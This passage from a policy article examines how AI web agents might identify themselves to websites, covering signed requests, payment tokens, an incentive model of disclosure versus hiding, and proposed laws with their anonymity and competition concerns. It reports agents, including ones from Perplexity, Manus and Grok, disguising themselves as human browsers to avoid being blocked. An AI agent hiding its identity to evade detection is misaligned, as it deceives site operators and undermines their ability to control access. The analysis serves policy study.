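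The standard is behind schedule. Elimelech reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force set April 30, 2026 as the target for sending the specifications for approval, but its working group published the first version of Meunier and Major's text as an official group draft only in September. That draft expires on March 5, 2027 and may change before then. Some software still sends an older form of one of the headers, so sites may have to accept both forms.

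Card companies have gone further because they can check who receives payment details. According to VentureBeat, an approved agent under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs its requests to a shop. It tells the shop that it intends to browse or buy and whether the customer already has an account there, and it can include payment details. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare, checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents.

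Visa also vets agent providers and replaces card numbers with digital tokens tied to a particular agent. Another agent can't spend with a copied token, and the card's issuer can distinguish the agent's purchases from the customer's own. These tokens are stronger evidence of the customer's consent than a signature alone, but they cover only payments.

Mastercard is building Web Bot Auth into its Agent Pay scheme, and American Express plans to use it too, according to Digital Transactions. The companies have described how their schemes work but haven't shown what share of agents' purchases uses them.

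### Why an honest provider may lose business

A provider has little reason to identify its agent if sites block every agent that does so. Let *v* be the value of a completed visit to the provider, *a* the chance that a site admits an agent that identifies itself, and *d* the chance that the site detects and blocks one that doesn't. Let *L* be the penalty for each detected visit. Identification pays better when:

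*a* × *v* > (1 − *d*) × *v* − *d* × *L*

The left side is the expected return from identifying the agent, and the right side is the expected return from hiding it. The table uses a value of $1 per visit.

| Situation | Admits identified agents (*a*) | Detects hidden agents (*d*) | Penalty (*L*) | Return if identified | Return if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites block identified agents | 0% | 5% | $0 | $0.00 | $0.95 |
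| The law guarantees access | 100% | 5% | $0 | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| Detection improves | 0% | 95% | $0 | $0.00 | $0.05 |
| Detection improves and half of sites admit agents | 50% | 95% | $0 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Hidden agents face liability | 0% | 5% | $50 | $0.00 | −$1.55 |

Perplexity's choice at Amazon was close to the first row, and so was the result for Manus in the FP-Agent study.

Guaranteeing access to identified agents makes identification more profitable than hiding, but only by five cents a visit, and registration and signing could easily cost more than that. If sites still refuse every identified agent, better detection can't make identification the more profitable choice, because even if sites caught every hidden agent, both choices would earn nothing.

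Liability has a different flaw, which is that a provider might withdraw its agent and leave users without one. With a $50 penalty, the provider loses money by hiding but still earns nothing by identifying itself. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act has this problem because it punishes disguise without giving disclosed agents a right of access. Its supporters openly want to refuse some of those agents. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* presents the bill as a way for publishers to block "bad bots".

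Access and enforcement work better together. The AI AGENT Act would give registered agents a way to access sites, and the FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules. Penalties would have less effect on operators abroad or on people who run open-source agents at home, so sites would still need some way to detect agents.

Even without a law, sites may also admit agents if blocking them costs money. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A shop that blocks a shopping agent, rather than a crawler, may lose a sale as well as traffic. But a shop that earns much of its income from advertisements might still prefer losing a few orders to admitting agents.

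*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file listing what agents may do, which somewhat resembles SAEP, ByteDance's protocol for its phone assistant. A site could allow searches but forbid reviews, for example, and concentrate its detection on agents that ignore the file. Honesty would then be more worthwhile, because the site would admit more compliant agents and catch more of the others. The proposal assumes that many providers would comply if sites gave them the chance. That is plausible for large companies with reputations to protect, but the file cannot make an agent obey.

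### Anonymity, gatekeepers and rivals

The most serious objection to mandatory disclosure is that it could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. EFF (2018) argued that enforcing the bill that became California's bot law could unmask the human speakers behind bots. In 2026 EFF made a similar argument against New York's bill, because journalists, security researchers and privacy tools all use automated visits that don't reveal who is looking. The Internet Archive (2026) asked New York's governor to veto the bill.

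Supporters can reply that an agent may identify its provider without identifying its user. Millions of customers could use the same assistant, and its signature would be the same for all of them. That protects a shopper with a popular agent, but not a reporter who writes and runs a small program alone, because the reporter is the provider. New York's bill would also let news organisations subpoena internet companies for an alleged violator's identity before filing a lawsuit. A law could exempt research and journalism, or require disclosure only for actions inside an account, where the platform already knows the customer.

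In EFF's *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) make a related objection to the federal bill. They accept that aggressive crawlers can slow websites down or take them offline, but argue that sites should use technical measures against them instead of ending anonymity. This is persuasive for overloaded servers, but it doesn't help a shop that needs to know which provider to contact when an agent places a wrong order. An ordinary rate limit can also miss a crawler that spreads its requests over many addresses. PPC Land describes a single question to xAI's chatbot Grok that led to 16 requests from 12 addresses, all disguised as human browsers.

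Disclosure could also give the companies that check signatures too much power. Cloudflare decides which agents meet its policy, and Visa decides which ones to approve. Web Bot Auth lets any provider publish a key and any site check it without Cloudflare's involvement, but a small shop is unlikely to investigate hundreds of unfamiliar providers. It will probably rely on its security company's list, and may block a new provider's agent that has a valid signature but isn't on that list. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a choice of several independent lists would reduce the risk.

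The third danger is discrimination against rivals' agents. A reliable signature would help Amazon find and refuse agents that compete with its own assistant, Rufus. Signatures could also give an excluded provider better evidence that a shop refused its agent while admitting others, but that evidence is useful only if the law limits such refusals. The AI AGENT Act would require platforms to offer outside agents access "functionally equivalent" to what their own agents get, and to report refusals to the FTC. Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over what counts as equivalent. For instance, a shop could admit every registered agent but show delivery dates and discounts sooner to its own.
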